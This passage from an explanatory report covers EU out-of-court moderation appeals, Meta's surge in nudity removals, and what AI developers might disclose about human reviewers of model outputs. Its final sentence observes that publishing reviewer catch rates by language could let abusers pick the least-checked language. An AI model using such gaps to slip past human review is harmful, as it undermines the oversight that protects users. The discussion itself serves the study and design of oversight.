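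Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Belgium sent the most eligible disputes per person, but campaign groups in Belgium, Slovakia and Poland submitted large batches about hateful posts, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) note in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that users currently pay nothing and platforms pay regardless of who wins, which they believe encourages quantity over quality. The figures may soon shift again because Meta has four months to make complaining simpler on Facebook and Instagram, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

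Reversals are still useful as a warning. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta was probably removing more innocent posts than before, though we can't tell how many from the appeals. An organization could watch for the same pattern at its own sites and send reference cases to any office where successful complaints suddenly rise.

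### Disclosure by AI developers

AI developers also rely on people in different places, including contractors, to review what their systems produce. EU reporting rules for platforms are starting to apply to these developers. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Search engines on the list must publish transparency reports twice a year, so outsiders will be able to check OpenAI's totals in some of the ways Trujillo and colleagues checked the platforms'.

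These reports may reveal little about whether reviewers are consistent. They cover content moderation on a service, which need not include the work of people who grade a model's answers during training. Judging by the platforms' reports, even complete totals will not show whether two contractors would make the same decision about the same output.

For outsiders to judge whether oversight is consistent, a developer would have to publish how many reference cases each location received, who set the answers, each location's catch rate and false override rate, and how often locations disagreed in blind reviews. It could do so without releasing any user's conversations. One good reason to withhold some of the detail is that people who want to abuse the system could use a table of catch rates by language to choose which language to use.
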